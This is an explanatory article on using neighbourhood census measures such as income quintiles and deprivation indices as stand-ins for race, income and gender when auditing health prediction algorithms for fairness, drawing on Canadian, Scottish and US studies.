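# Neighbourhood census data as a stand-in for race, income and gender in health algorithms

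## Health algorithms, fairness measures and what a proxy is

Health systems keep records on whole populations, and analysts use those records to build algorithms that predict who will fall ill, go into hospital or need long-term care. The records usually include a person's age, sex, address and medical history, but many omit race, income and gender, which are among the characteristics people care about most when they ask whether an algorithm is fair. Analysts often fill the gap with census data. They take a figure for the neighbourhood where a person lives, such as its median household income, and treat it as though it described the person. How well this works depends on what the analyst uses the figure for and how alike the people in the neighbourhood are.

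### Population records and risk scores

Population health data come from several sources, most of which exist for other purposes. An insurance registry lists everyone a health plan covers. Hospitals file a record of each stay, and physicians send insurers claims with a diagnosis code to get paid. Electronic health records add what clinicians enter during care, such as prescriptions and test results. Where these sources share a patient number, analysts can join them. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) joined Ontario's hospital discharge records to the province's database of registered persons, which gave about 9 million observations on 1.3 million people aged 65 or over. In Scotland, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues,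 2024) started from 468 million records on 5.8 million residents, covering five years of contacts with the health service.

The Scottish team was updating a health algorithm called SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which estimates, on a scale from 1 to 99, each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a summary by some of the developers. GPs can look up their own patients' scores and decide whom to contact before a crisis.

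The algorithm only ranks people, but a practice has time for a limited number of extra appointments, so the ranking affects who gets one. Small improvements in the ranking add up over a whole country. Liley and colleagues counted about 4,000 more people who later went into hospital among the 50,000 whom version 4 of SPARRA ranked highest than among the 50,000 whom version 3 ranked highest.

### Four measures from one table

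An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a model gives everyone either a 40% or a 5% chance of going into hospital, and a clinic offers extra care to everyone with the higher score. A year later, the clinic counts what happened in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | On the list, went into hospital | On the list, did not | Off the list, went into hospital | Off the list, did not |
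|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 240 | 30 | 570 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 45 | 855 |

The **true positive rate** is the share of people who went into hospital who were on the list. It is 160 of 190 in Group A, or 84%, and 40 of 85 in Group B, or 47%. More than half of the people in Group B who went into hospital were therefore never offered help. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of medication for opioid addiction, uses the usual term "equal opportunity" for a model whose true positive rates match across groups.

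The **false positive rate** is the share of people who stayed out of hospital but whom the model put on the list. It is 30% in Group A (240 of 810) and 7% in Group B (60 of 915). Whether a high rate hurts a group depends on what the list is for. If people on the list get a call from a nurse, Group A gets some help it did not need and the clinic pays for it. If the list were used to refuse treatment, the high rate would harm Group A.

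Models in use can show the same pattern of errors. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared several models on patients in Maryland and Florida. False positive rates were higher for Black and low-income patients, while false negative rates (100% minus the true positive rate) were higher for White patients and patients who were not low-income, meaning the models missed a larger share of their readmissions.

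The **balanced error rate** is the plain average of the two kinds of error:

balanced error rate = (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

The balanced error rate is (30% + 16%) / 2, or 23%, for Group A and (7% + 53%) / 2, or 30%, for Group B. Averaging the two error rates gives both classes equal weight, even when one is much larger. A model that put nobody from Group B on the list would be correct for 915 people in 1,000, but its balanced error rate would be 50%, the same as random guessing. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare dementia predictions in a Minnesota county and found that error was generally higher for people of lower socioeconomic status. However, a gap in the average does not show which kind of error caused it.

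**Calibration** means that the scores match what happens. Of the people with a score of 40%, about 40% should go into hospital. In the table, 160 of 400 do in Group A and 40 of 100 in Group B. The low scores are also calibrated, at 5% in both groups. If calibration differed between groups, the same score would mean a different risk in each. For example, if 55% of the people in Group B with a score of 40% went into hospital, they would be waiting behind people in Group A who had higher scores but less need.

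The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it finds 84% of future patients in Group A and 47% in Group B because the groups differ in underlying risk. In Group A, 19% of people went into hospital, compared with 8.5% in Group B, so many more people in Group A end up above the line. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) state in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* that a model cannot have equal calibration and equal error rates at once when admission rates differ between groups, unless it predicts perfectly. In their data from one Boston emergency department, 39% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients.

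Someone therefore has to choose a fairness measure based on the harm in question. Lett and colleagues suggest calibration when the worry is that some groups will lose their place in the queue, and low false negative rates when the worry is that doctors will wrongly send some groups home.

Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, found the same mix in SPARRA version 3. Calibration was generally good across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and location, but error rates varied widely. These error rates divide by a different total. The study's false negative measure is the share of people *below* a cutoff who went on to have an admission or die, which in the invented table would be 5% for both groups. By that measure, missed cases were more common among urban residents than rural ones.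 Among people above the cutoff, false alarms were more common in the least deprived fifth of areas than in the most deprived.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct such gaps. In the preprint of their study, Thoma and colleagues opposed changing SPARRA to close them, arguing that equal error rates would reduce overall accuracy and bring the population no obvious benefit. Lett and colleagues did adjust their models, and overall ranking accuracy hardly changed. This may be because their aims were more modest. They tried to reduce missed admissions in the worst-served group without requiring the same rate in every group.

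### Sensitive attributes and area-level proxies

To make these comparisons, the analyst must know who belongs to which group. Such a comparison is called a **fairness audit**, and the personal characteristic that defines the groups is a **sensitive attribute**. *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (Raza, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues, 2024) lists race, ethnicity, income, education, disability, sex and gender among these attributes. Canadians use the term "equity-deserving groups" for those who face barriers to fair treatment because of such attributes.

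In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025), Liu, Ning and colleagues found that 56% of 467 papers examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender, and 30% age. Noticeably fewer examined socioeconomic status. The reviewers had to combine sex and gender because so many papers did not distinguish them.

An **area-level proxy** is a census figure for the place where a person lives, which an analyst uses as if it described that person. In Canada, the place is often a dissemination area, which is the smallest unit with full census results and usually has a few hundred residents. The US counterparts are the block group and the larger census tract. Analysts use the patient's postal code or address to identify the area.

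The figure may be a single fact about the area. Statistics Canada's *When and How to Use Area-Level Measures for Health Analysis* (2026) describes how the agency ranks dissemination areas by household income and divides them into quintiles. Everyone in an area gets the same quintile, whatever they earn. Or the figure may be a deprivation index, a single score that combines census figures on matters such as income, education, work and housing. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* describes Scotland's index, which ranks small areas called datazones from most to least deprived.

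Analysts also use these figures to describe the neighbourhood itself. Statistics Canada distinguishes between using an area measure as a substitute for personal socioeconomic status and using it as a measure of surroundings, such as pollution or remoteness. A bad road to the nearest clinic, for example, is a feature of the place and affects rich and poor residents alike. The same number can serve either purpose, which is one reason papers are not always clear about which one applies.

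A proxy for a person's group is also different from a proxy for the outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a US algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

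### Three uses of a proxy

An analyst who has attached a neighbourhood figure to each patient can use it in three ways. It can be an **input** to the model, alongside age and diagnoses. It can define the groups in a **fairness audit**. Or it can define the groups for a **correction**, a change to the training data, the model or its scores that is meant to make the results fairer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the last two uses proxy fairness, which means using a substitute attribute to measure or enforce fairness.

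Ghazalbash and colleagues did all three in a single study that aimed to predict delayed discharge. Discharge is delayed when a patient is well enough to leave hospital but has no suitable place to go. The model's inputs included residential instability, a neighbourhood score that reflects factors such as how many residents live alone or do not own their homes. They compared the model's performance for patients from the most unstable fifth of areas with its performance for everyone else. Then they fitted a separate curve for each group to turn raw scores into probabilities, so that predicted risk would be closer to observed risk in both.

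Other studies combine the uses differently. SPARRA uses the Scottish deprivation index as an input. Thoma and colleagues used the same index to form audit groups, but made no correction. Liu, Garg and colleagues did not use neighbourhood deprivation as an input to their dementia models, but used it to audit and correct them. For the correction, they added synthetic patients to the training data until the deprived and less deprived groups were the same size.

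A wrong guess about a person does different damage in each use, so it helps to keep the uses apart. A neighbourhood figure used as an input only has to improve the prediction, and it may do that even for a well-off patient in a poor area, if the area itself affects health. Wrong guesses matter more in an audit, because each one puts someone in the wrong group and can distort the gap that the audit reports. In a correction, wrong guesses give some people an adjustment intended for others and leave out some of the people it was intended for.

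### How to measure a proxy's accuracy

Where the true attribute is available for at least some people, an analyst can check the proxy against it. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 have low incomes. The proxy places 200 people in the low-income group, because they live in low-income neighbourhoods, and 50 of those 200 really do have low incomes. Four figures describe how well it did:

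- **Sensitivity** is the share of the group's members whom the proxy finds: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-members whom it correctly leaves out: 750 of 900, or 83%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of real members among those it places in the group: 50 of 200, or 25%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of real non-members among those it leaves out: 750 of 800, or 94%.

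Clinical papers often use "sensitivity" for an algorithm's true positive rate as well. The calculation is the same, but it is applied to predictions of what will happen to people rather than to guesses about characteristics such as their race or income. Makkad, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status*, applied this kind of proxy check to Ohio birth records, testing how closely a census-tract deprivation index matched the parent's insurance status and education.

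A proxy can look respectable on one of these figures and poor on another. The one in the example has a specificity of 83%, yet three out of four people it labels as low-income are not. The predictive values also depend on how common the group is. If *p* is the group's share of the population, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

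With the same sensitivity and specificity, raising *p* from 10% to 30% increases the positive predictive value from 25% to 56%. A proxy that works fairly well for a large group may therefore work poorly for a small one, and a result from one city may not apply to another with a different population.

All these errors come from the **ecological fallacy**, the mistake of reading a group average as a fact about each member. Statistics Canada applies the term to the assumption that everyone in an area shares the same characteristics. It treats personal and neighbourhood socioeconomic status as distinct but moderately correlated, each with its own influence on health. Similarly, a relationship that holds across areas may not hold among the people living in them. For example, areas with lower incomes may have more hospital admissions even if their poorer residents are not the ones being admitted.

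This can happen even when the census is accurate. In a city's poorest neighbourhood, 40% of residents may have low incomes. An analyst who labels every resident there as low-income will be wrong about six in ten of them.

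## Why race, income and gender are missing from population health data

Analysts use neighbourhood figures largely because most health records do not include each person's race, income and gender. The reasons differ by attribute. Canadian hospitals rarely ask about income because they can treat patients without knowing it. Race is often missing because governments, staff and patients have had reasons not to record it. Gender is often missing because forms record the patient's sex and have no separate box for gender.

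### Records for care and payment

*Co-creating an Inclusion, Diversity, Equity, and Accessibility (IDEA) Strategy* (Stirling, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments and health organisations usually collect population health data to run services rather than to do research, and the fields reflect that purpose. For example, the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) compiles a database of emergency and outpatient visits from hospitals across the country. According to CIHI's *NACRS Data Elements, 2024–2025* (2024), hospitals must submit each patient's health card number, birth date and postal code, but can choose whether to submit education, Indigenous identity and "racialized group", the Canadian term for race as a social category. The database has no field for income.

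This also helps explain why neighbourhood proxies are so common, since nearly every record has a postal code.

### What the main Canadian databases hold

CIHI uses the term **equity stratifier** for a characteristic that divides the population into groups whose differences in health or care may be unfair. CIHI's *Resources for measuring health inequalities* (2022) lists eight: age, sex at birth, gender, income, geographic location, racialized group, Indigenous identity and education. CIHI's inventory of the stratifiers in selected health datasets separates those recorded for each person from those available only for an area.

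CIHI's *Pan-Canadian Dialogue to Advance the Measurement of Equity in Health Care* (2016) lists what 14 data sources held about each person at the time. All six sources in the table below held age, sex and postal code. "Partly" means that the data were incomplete, had many non-responses or needed further checking.

| Data source in 2016 | Education | Indigenous identity | Ethnicity or race | Income |
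|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | No | Partly | No | No |
| Emergency and outpatient visits | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Physician billing | No | No | No | No |
| Continuing care | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Home care | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Organ replacement register | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the 14 sources, only the organ register and a database of patient experience surveys included data on ethnicity or race, and none included data on income. The emergency and outpatient database has since gained an optional field for racialized group.

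An analyst who needs a missing stratifier can use a neighbourhood figure or link the patient to another record, such as a census return. CIHI reported in 2016 that national comparisons had mostly used neighbourhood figures. Even the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, which could link residents' health records to data from schools, social services and courts, used neighbourhood figures for income. But linkage can supply personal income, as well as race and education. In *Exploring variations in patient safety events across equity-deserving populations*, Riley, De Prophetis and colleagues linked hospital records to the 2016 census to compare rates of harm in hospital by all three.

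CIHI's reporting rules reflect what data are available. Since 2023, its reports have had to break results down, where applicable, by age, sex or gender, urban or rural location, and income quintile (the person's own or their neighbourhood's), according to Kaye (2025), in *Health Equity and Social Determinants of Health*. The list does not include racialized group.

### Countries that avoid recording race

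Some countries deliberately limit the collection of data on race. French law generally forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. French statisticians mostly use nationality and country of birth instead, but these cannot distinguish between a Black person and a white person who were both born in France to French parents.

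Every resident of Sweden has a ten-digit identity number, and CIHI's 2016 report describes how researchers use it to link health registries to income, occupation and country of birth. They can therefore study personal income without a neighbourhood proxy, but country of birth is only a rough guide to race.

Canada has no such ban, and its census asks about race, but its health systems do not routinely ask patients to report their race or Indigenous identity (*Considerations collecting data race and Indigenous identity during health card renewal*, 2023). Jamieson, Blair and colleagues argue in *Race-based sampling, measurement and monitoring in health data* (2025) that this gap has held back research on racial inequities in Canada, and that surveys have not filled it. Black people made up 4.3% of the population in the 2021 census, so an ordinary health survey reaches few of them.

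Jamieson and colleagues looked at how the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand deal with the problem. The US Health and Retirement Study, for example, used census data to find block groups where Black people headed more than 10% of households, and sampled more people there. This raised the Black share of its sample from 10% to 18.6%. The survey team used the census figure only to decide where to look for participants, so it did not record white residents of those block groups as Black.

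### Blank fields and mismatched categories

The United States records race far more often than Canada does, but the data are patchy. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients may have to give their race several times, to institutions that use different categories. No general rule requires health organisations to record race promptly or in a standard way. Since 2016, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, has required states to plan how to compare health outcomes by group, but reporting became voluntary. As of 2025, federal regulations were due to require states to report core quality measures by race from 2027.

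Canada has similar problems even when its databases include these fields. In its continuing care database, CIHI found in 2016 that Indigenous identity was missing for less than 2% of people in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, 14% in Nova Scotia and 100% in Alberta. A national comparison based on that field would have left out Alberta. The number of response categories for education also varied between databases, from seven to nine.

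Differences also arise within a single agency. Ontario Health, which oversees the province's health services, runs several programmes that ask patients about their background. Its *Guidance for the Collection and Use of Sociodemographic Data for Equity Analytics* (2024) acknowledges that these programmes word their questions differently, and that some accept free text while others offer a fixed list of answers. This makes it hard to compare the same minority group across programmes.

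The meaning of a race entry also depends on who fills it in. CIHI defines racialized group as the patient's own description. If a clerk instead guesses from the patient's face or surname, the entry records the clerk's impression, and an analyst usually cannot tell it from a self-reported entry.

### Distrust and fear of misuse

Some people have good reasons not to answer questions about their race, income or gender. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (CAEP, 2023) warns that collecting this data without a clear plan to reduce inequities could perpetuate discrimination. It cites past misuse of race data, which led people to treat race as a biological rather than a social factor.

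Stirling and colleagues describe a related harm, in which analysts reinforce a stereotype about Indigenous people by reporting their overrepresentation in child welfare or the justice system without mentioning colonialism or racism. The researchers add that some people are absent from health records altogether because stigma or fears for their safety keep them away from services. Adding questions to forms would not bring these people into the data.

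For Indigenous peoples, the issue is also who controls the data. Ontario Health's 2024 guidance lists Indigenous identity as a core item but leaves the question wording blank. The agency said its programmes should not use the questions until First Nations, Inuit, Métis and urban Indigenous partners approved them. Toronto hospitals had already learned that engaging Indigenous communities late could delay use of the data.

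### Sex recorded in place of gender

Most digital health systems in Canada have a single field that mixes sex and gender, according to Kaye. In the emergency and outpatient database, the field is called "Recorded Sex or Gender", but its description mentions only the patient's sex. One hospital might enter a transgender woman's sex at birth and another her gender. Neither the record nor neighbourhood data would show which one a hospital had entered.

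To work around missing gender data, researchers have tried to identify transgender people by searching records for diagnosis codes and hormone prescriptions. Stirling and colleagues warn that this method may reinforce the assumption that all transgender people undergo some form of medical transition. It could also miss anyone who has not, so the group labelled "transgender" in an audit would contain mainly people who had sought a particular kind of care.

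### What late answers do to comparisons

If data were missing at random, the patients with complete records would be a smaller but still representative sample. Gosciak and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with US primary care records in which race was missing at first but recorded later, so they could compare the result an analyst would have reported early on with the result from complete data.

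One study measured delays in recording patients' race, using a registry that covered more than 1,000 practices in all 50 states. Each update to a patient's record carried a date, which showed when race first appeared. The main sample was 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually known. The delay was measured from the first point at which the registry could have received the patient's race. About 74% of patients had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days.

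Patients with delays were older than those without, made more visits and had higher rates of all six health outcomes in the study, which included diabetes, high blood pressure and certain tests. They were also more likely to be White (81% compared with 77%) and less likely to be Hispanic (10% compared with 14%).

Gosciak and colleagues then recreated an assessment of the first three months of 2018, using 1.8 million patients. Right after those months ended, race was available for only 59% of the patients. They calculated how common each outcome was in each racial group, first with those patients and then with everyone. The health data stayed the same, so any difference between the two results came from the missing race entries.

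The early estimates were off by an average of 2.15 percentage points across all groups and outcomes. They were nearly always too low, because sicker patients were more likely to be missing. For a test that monitors diabetes, the early rate among Hispanic patients was 5.6 points too low.

Such errors partly cancel when an analyst compares two groups. The rates for the diabetes test were between 3.6 and 5.6 points too low in every group, so the gaps between groups were wrong by only 1.3 points on average. Errors cancel less when they are uneven. The early rate for electrocardiograms was 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients but 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, so the gap between them was off by nearly 4 points.

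Estimates could be less accurate for smaller areas. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Asian and Pacific Islander patients and Hispanic patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. Among individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points, so a clinic checking the fairness of its own care could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

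The researchers also tried filling in missing race data with a common method that uses first names, surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to each group. This made the estimated rates for individual groups more accurate on average, but it significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three of the six outcomes. It also often overestimated rates for minority groups.

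The study cannot fully explain the delays. Its dates show when the registry received the information, so some of the delay happened after the patient had answered. Delay was strongly related to which record software a practice used, which suggests administrative causes. Patients' reluctance seemed to matter little, because the share of White patients among those whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race was similar to the share in the rest of the data. However, the study left out roughly 11% of patients because their race never became available, and reluctance may be more common among them.

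### How seldom studies look

Even when data on some attributes exist, researchers often do not use them to check for unfairness. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch studies from 2021 to early 2025 that trained models on public health problems. Thirty (86%) did not mention sensitive attributes. The other five barely mentioned them, typically listing sex or age in a table. None checked whether the model made more errors for some groups than for others.

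The reviewers screened only the top results of two Google Scholar searches, so the exact percentage may not hold for all Dutch research. Still, missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the studies had collected sociodemographic data or divided their participants by sex. By contrast, more than half of the papers in the review by Liu, Ning and colleagues examined race or ethnicity, but those papers were about fairness, so their researchers had already chosen to consider such characteristics.

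An earlier review, *Bias in machine learning applications to address non-communicable diseases at a population-level* (Birdi, Rabet and colleagues, 2024), covered 65 studies worldwide that used machine learning on chronic diseases at the population level. It found few attempts to reduce bias, and most of those dealt with sex. Sex is also the sensitive attribute, besides age, that health records most reliably contain, so researchers are probably correcting for the attributes they have data on.

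### Asking patients directly

The most direct remedy is to ask people, and parts of Canada have done so for years. Community health centres in Ontario began asking more than 20 years ago, according to the Alliance for Healthier Communities' *Sociodemographic Data Collection*. Toronto hospitals have had to ask patients eight questions about their background since 2013. According to CIHI's 2016 report, hospitals had technical trouble storing the answers in their electronic records, and support from senior management was critical to fixing it.

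In 2023, Manitoba announced that hospitals across the province would ask patients to state their race or ethnicity on admission. It was the first Canadian jurisdiction to do this, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Manitoba to collect racial data in hospitals* (2023). The province follows a national standard for race and Indigenous identity data that CIHI published in 2022, and patients give consent at registration, according to Canadian Healthcare Network.

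In 2023, British Columbia's statistics agency ran a central survey that collected racial and other identity information on more than 200,000 people, according to Wellesley Institute's *Anti-Racism Research in B.C* (2024). The survey covered fewer than one in twenty residents, so it would have no entry for most patients in a hospital file. The province also has data standards for racial and Indigenous identity, and it updated its guidelines for using them in January 2026.

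Ontario Health's guidance sets out ten core items, including racialized group, income, gender identity and transgender identity. The income item covers the family's total income before tax, in seven bands, and how many people that income supports. Patients can decline to answer. The agency is adopting the standard in its own programmes that already collect such data, but for everyone else the guidance is "not meant to be prescriptive". In *Policy brief*, Wadehra calls on the Ontario government to make collection mandatory.

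CIHI has been developing a common set of definitions, the Pan-Canadian Health Data Content Framework. It released the first version in September 2024 and the second in September 2025. The framework has separate entries for gender identity, sex at birth, recorded sex or gender, racialized group and household income. CIHI's first national standards for gender, sex and sexual orientation were open for public comment until late November 2025.

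These definitions specify how a hospital should record an answer, but they do not require anyone to ask the question. CIHI's experience with homelessness suggests that a requirement can greatly increase recording. Hospitals already had a diagnosis code for homelessness when CIHI made its use mandatory in 2018, and Kaye reports that recording rose by 84% that year. Uptake still varied between provinces.

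A rule for hospitals also covers only people who go to hospital. *Considerations collecting data race and Indigenous identity during health card renewal* therefore proposes asking people about their race and Indigenous identity when they apply for or renew their health cards. Nearly everyone with public insurance has to do this, including people who rarely see a doctor, and a single answer could be linked to every database that uses the card number.

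## How a postal code is turned into a neighbourhood measure

Suppose a hospital record lists a 70-year-old patient's diabetes and postal code. To assign the patient to an income group, an analyst finds the dissemination area that the postal code belongs to, looks up the area's rank on household income, and copies that rank into the patient's record. Each step involves choices and approximations that can change the result.

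### From postal code to dissemination area

Canadian analysts usually find the census area for a postal code using the Postal Code Conversion File Plus (PCCF+), a program with lookup tables that Statistics Canada updates regularly. CIHI's *Measuring Health Inequalities* toolkit explains how to use the program to assign income quintiles. Version 8D of PCCF+ uses areas from the 2021 census and postal codes up to December 2025, according to Statistics Canada (2026).

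This step is easy if the patient lives on an ordinary city street. Wilkins and Peters (2012) report in *PCCF+ Version 5K User's Guide* that an ordinary urban postal code covered an average of 31 people in the 2001 census, so most of these codes match a single dissemination area. A rural code covered an average of 1,129 people, who may live in several dissemination areas. About a fifth of the population had a rural code.

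Two methods are common for postal codes that span several areas. The standard conversion file has a "single link" that assigns every record to the area with the most dwellings, according to the University of Toronto Map and Data Library's *PCCF+ Guide*. PCCF+ instead picks an area at random for each record, weighted by population. If 75% of the people with a postal code live in area A and 25% in area B, each record has a 75% chance of being assigned to A. For urban codes without population weights, the program assigns records to the possible areas in turn.

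Wilkins and Peters compared the two methods with 2006 census data by adding up the errors in each area's population. The errors came to 37.4% of the total population with the single link and 7.6% with PCCF+. These figures measure whether each area gets the right *number* of people, which is what random allocation is designed to achieve, not how many individuals end up in the right area. In the example above, if patients are spread out like the rest of the population, random allocation puts 62.5% of them in the right area (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while the single link gets 75% right by sending everyone to A.

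PCCF+ is therefore the better tool for counting cases by area, but the neighbourhood label it gives an individual rural patient depends partly on chance.

### From household income to quintile

The next step is to measure the area's income. A family of four needs more money than a person living alone, so Statistics Canada adjusts income for household size. Wilkins and Peters give the 2001 adjustment values as 1 for one person, 1.24 for two, 1.53 for three, 1.94 for four or five, and 2.44 for six or more. On this scale, a family of four with an income of $60,000 is about as well off as a single person with $31,000. The current measure uses the median household income in each area, before or after tax, and still adjusts for household size.

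Statistics Canada then ranks the areas and divides them into quintiles with roughly equal populations, from 1 (the poorest) to 5 (the richest). PCCF+ includes one ranking for the whole country and another within each city. In the city version, the places in a province outside its cities and larger towns are ranked together as one group.

This choice can change a patient's label. Suppose the adjusted income in the patient's area is $48,000. The table shows where that income would fall under invented cut-offs, given in thousands of dollars.

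| Ranking | Quintile 1 | Quintile 2 | Quintile 3 | Quintile 4 | Quintile 5 | Label at $48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a wealthy city | Under 50 | 50–58 | 58–66 | 66–78 | Over 78 | 1 |
| Across Canada | Under 38 | 38–45 | 45–52 | 52–62 | Over 62 | 3 |
| Within a poorer city | Under 30 | 30–35 | 35–40 | 40–46 | Over 46 | 5 |

A patient in a wealthy city can live in a neighbourhood that ranks among the poorest there but in the middle nationally. In a poorer city, the same neighbourhood would rank among the richest.

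Wilkins and Peters favour ranking neighbourhoods within each city because housing costs vary between cities, and because about a fifth of each city's people then fall in each quintile. With the national ranking, a hospital in a wealthy city might have too few patients in quintile 1 to check how an algorithm treats them. But a national audit that uses city rankings will group together people from neighbourhoods with very different incomes. CIHI advises analysts to choose a ranking that suits the region they are studying, such as a provincial ranking to reflect the range of incomes within one province.

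PCCF+ offers each of the two rankings for income before and after tax, so "neighbourhood income quintile" can mean any of four measures. A study that does not specify which one it used is hard to reproduce.

### Scores that combine several census figures

Income is only one aspect of disadvantage, so some analysts use a deprivation index instead. Many of these indices use factor analysis or a related method called principal component analysis. Both methods find figures that tend to rise and fall together across areas, such as unemployment and poverty, and calculate a weight for each one. An area's score is then a weighted sum:

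score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *w* is the weight of each figure, and *z* is how many standard deviations the area is from the average on that figure. Converting the figures to *z* values, known as standardising, puts dollars and percentages on a common scale so they can be added.

The **Canadian Index of Multiple Deprivation** combines 21 census figures for each dissemination area into four separate scores: residential instability, economic dependency, situational vulnerability and ethnocultural composition. Statistics Canada's *Canadian Index of Multiple Deprivation 2021* divides each score into quintiles, from 1 (least deprived) to 5 (most deprived). Income quintiles run in the opposite direction, with 1 the poorest, so an analyst who confuses the two scales will swap the groups.

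The **Ontario Marginalization Index** is the provincial version of an older Canadian index that Statistics Canada used as the model for its own. It also has four scores, for households and dwellings, material resources, age and labour force, and racialized and newcomer populations. The last score is high where many residents are immigrants or racialized, whether or not they are poor. An analyst who averages the four scores would therefore rate an immigrant neighbourhood as more deprived than an otherwise identical one.

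Three indices are common in the United States:

- The **Area Deprivation Index** (ADI) is a weighted sum of 17 figures on income, education, employment, housing and household characteristics. It ranks block groups nationally on a scale up to 100, the most deprived.
- The **Social Deprivation Index** uses factor analysis to combine seven figures: poverty, low education, single-parent households, renting, crowding, lack of a car and non-employment.
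- The **Social Vulnerability Index** (SVI) comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which designed it to find communities that would need help in a disaster. The 2018 version has 15 figures, including age, disability, English ability and minority status. It has no weights. Each area gets a percentile rank on every figure, and the sum of those ranks determines its overall rank.

Researchers often use these indices for purposes their designers did not intend. Abdul-Mutakabbir (2025), in *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*, found that some studies of hospital infections use the overall SVI as a stand-in for socioeconomic status, even though it also counts older people, children and people with disabilities.

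### Two indices, two answers

Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*, tested whether the choice of index matters. They ranked 71,724 US census tracts on both the ADI and the SVI and divided each ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles. The correlation between the two indices was only 0.51. Just 44.4% of tracts fell in the same or neighbouring deciles on the two indices, and 6.3% were at least six deciles apart.

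Of the tracts in the most vulnerable tenth by the SVI, 19.4% were in the least deprived 40% by the ADI, but only 1.3% of the tracts in the most deprived tenth by the ADI were in the least vulnerable 40% by the SVI.

Nearly all the tracts in the larger group were urban, with clusters in New York City and the San Francisco Bay Area. Their median home value was about $426,000, compared with $77,000 in tracts that both indices rated as highly deprived. Yet the typical family income was only about 28% higher, and 17% of households were overcrowded, compared with 7%. Patients from these tracts would count as disadvantaged in an audit that used the SVI, but as relatively well off in one that used the ADI.

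Some disagreement is expected because the two indices are meant to measure different things. Rollings and colleagues also had to average the ADI's block-group scores to get a figure for each tract, which may have affected the results. They note that earlier studies found larger differences between indices in smaller areas, so the true disagreement may be greater.

### The dispute over home values

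*Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, a 2023 critique, offers an explanation for the pattern in expensive cities. According to the paper, the ADI scores published on the Neighborhood Atlas website are calculated by adding up raw figures without standardising them, although some are in dollars and others in percentages. Suppose two areas differ by $300,000 in home value and by 10 percentage points in unemployment. If both figures had the same weight, the difference in home value would count 30,000 times as much.

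According to the critique, median home value and median income together account for more than 99% of the variation in scores, so the other 15 figures barely affect them. Where homes are very expensive relative to incomes, home value alone makes up more than 85% of the raw score. The census figure for home value covers only owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can make a neighbourhood of poor renters look well off.

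This can be true even though poverty, income and education are usually described as having the largest weights in the ADI. A figure's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies, and if the figures aren't standardised, one in dollars varies far more than a percentage.

The ADI's defenders point to its record in research. In the title of a 2023 article, Amy Kind, who led the index's 2014 update, and two colleagues called it "the most scientifically validated" tool of its kind. Rollings and colleagues also cite a review of 21 indices that found none ideal for national policy, but experts recommended three for immediate use, including the ADI and SVI.

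However, the critics mainly object to how the score is calculated, and a good research record does not resolve that objection. An index that mostly reflects home values and income could still predict hospital readmissions well, because both are related to health. That would make it a useful input to an algorithm, but not a reliable way to identify disadvantaged patients in San Francisco.

### Old data and bad addresses

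Even with a sound index, an analyst can assign a patient to the wrong neighbourhood or use an outdated figure. These errors can occur whether or not the patient resembles their neighbours.

The census figures may be out of date. The 2021 census measured income for 2020, when pandemic benefits temporarily raised many low incomes. A patient admitted to hospital in 2026 may therefore get a label based on what the neighbours earned six years earlier. If developers have since replaced old apartment blocks with expensive condominiums, the label may describe people who no longer live there. Statistics Canada also warns that the components of a deprivation index change at different speeds.

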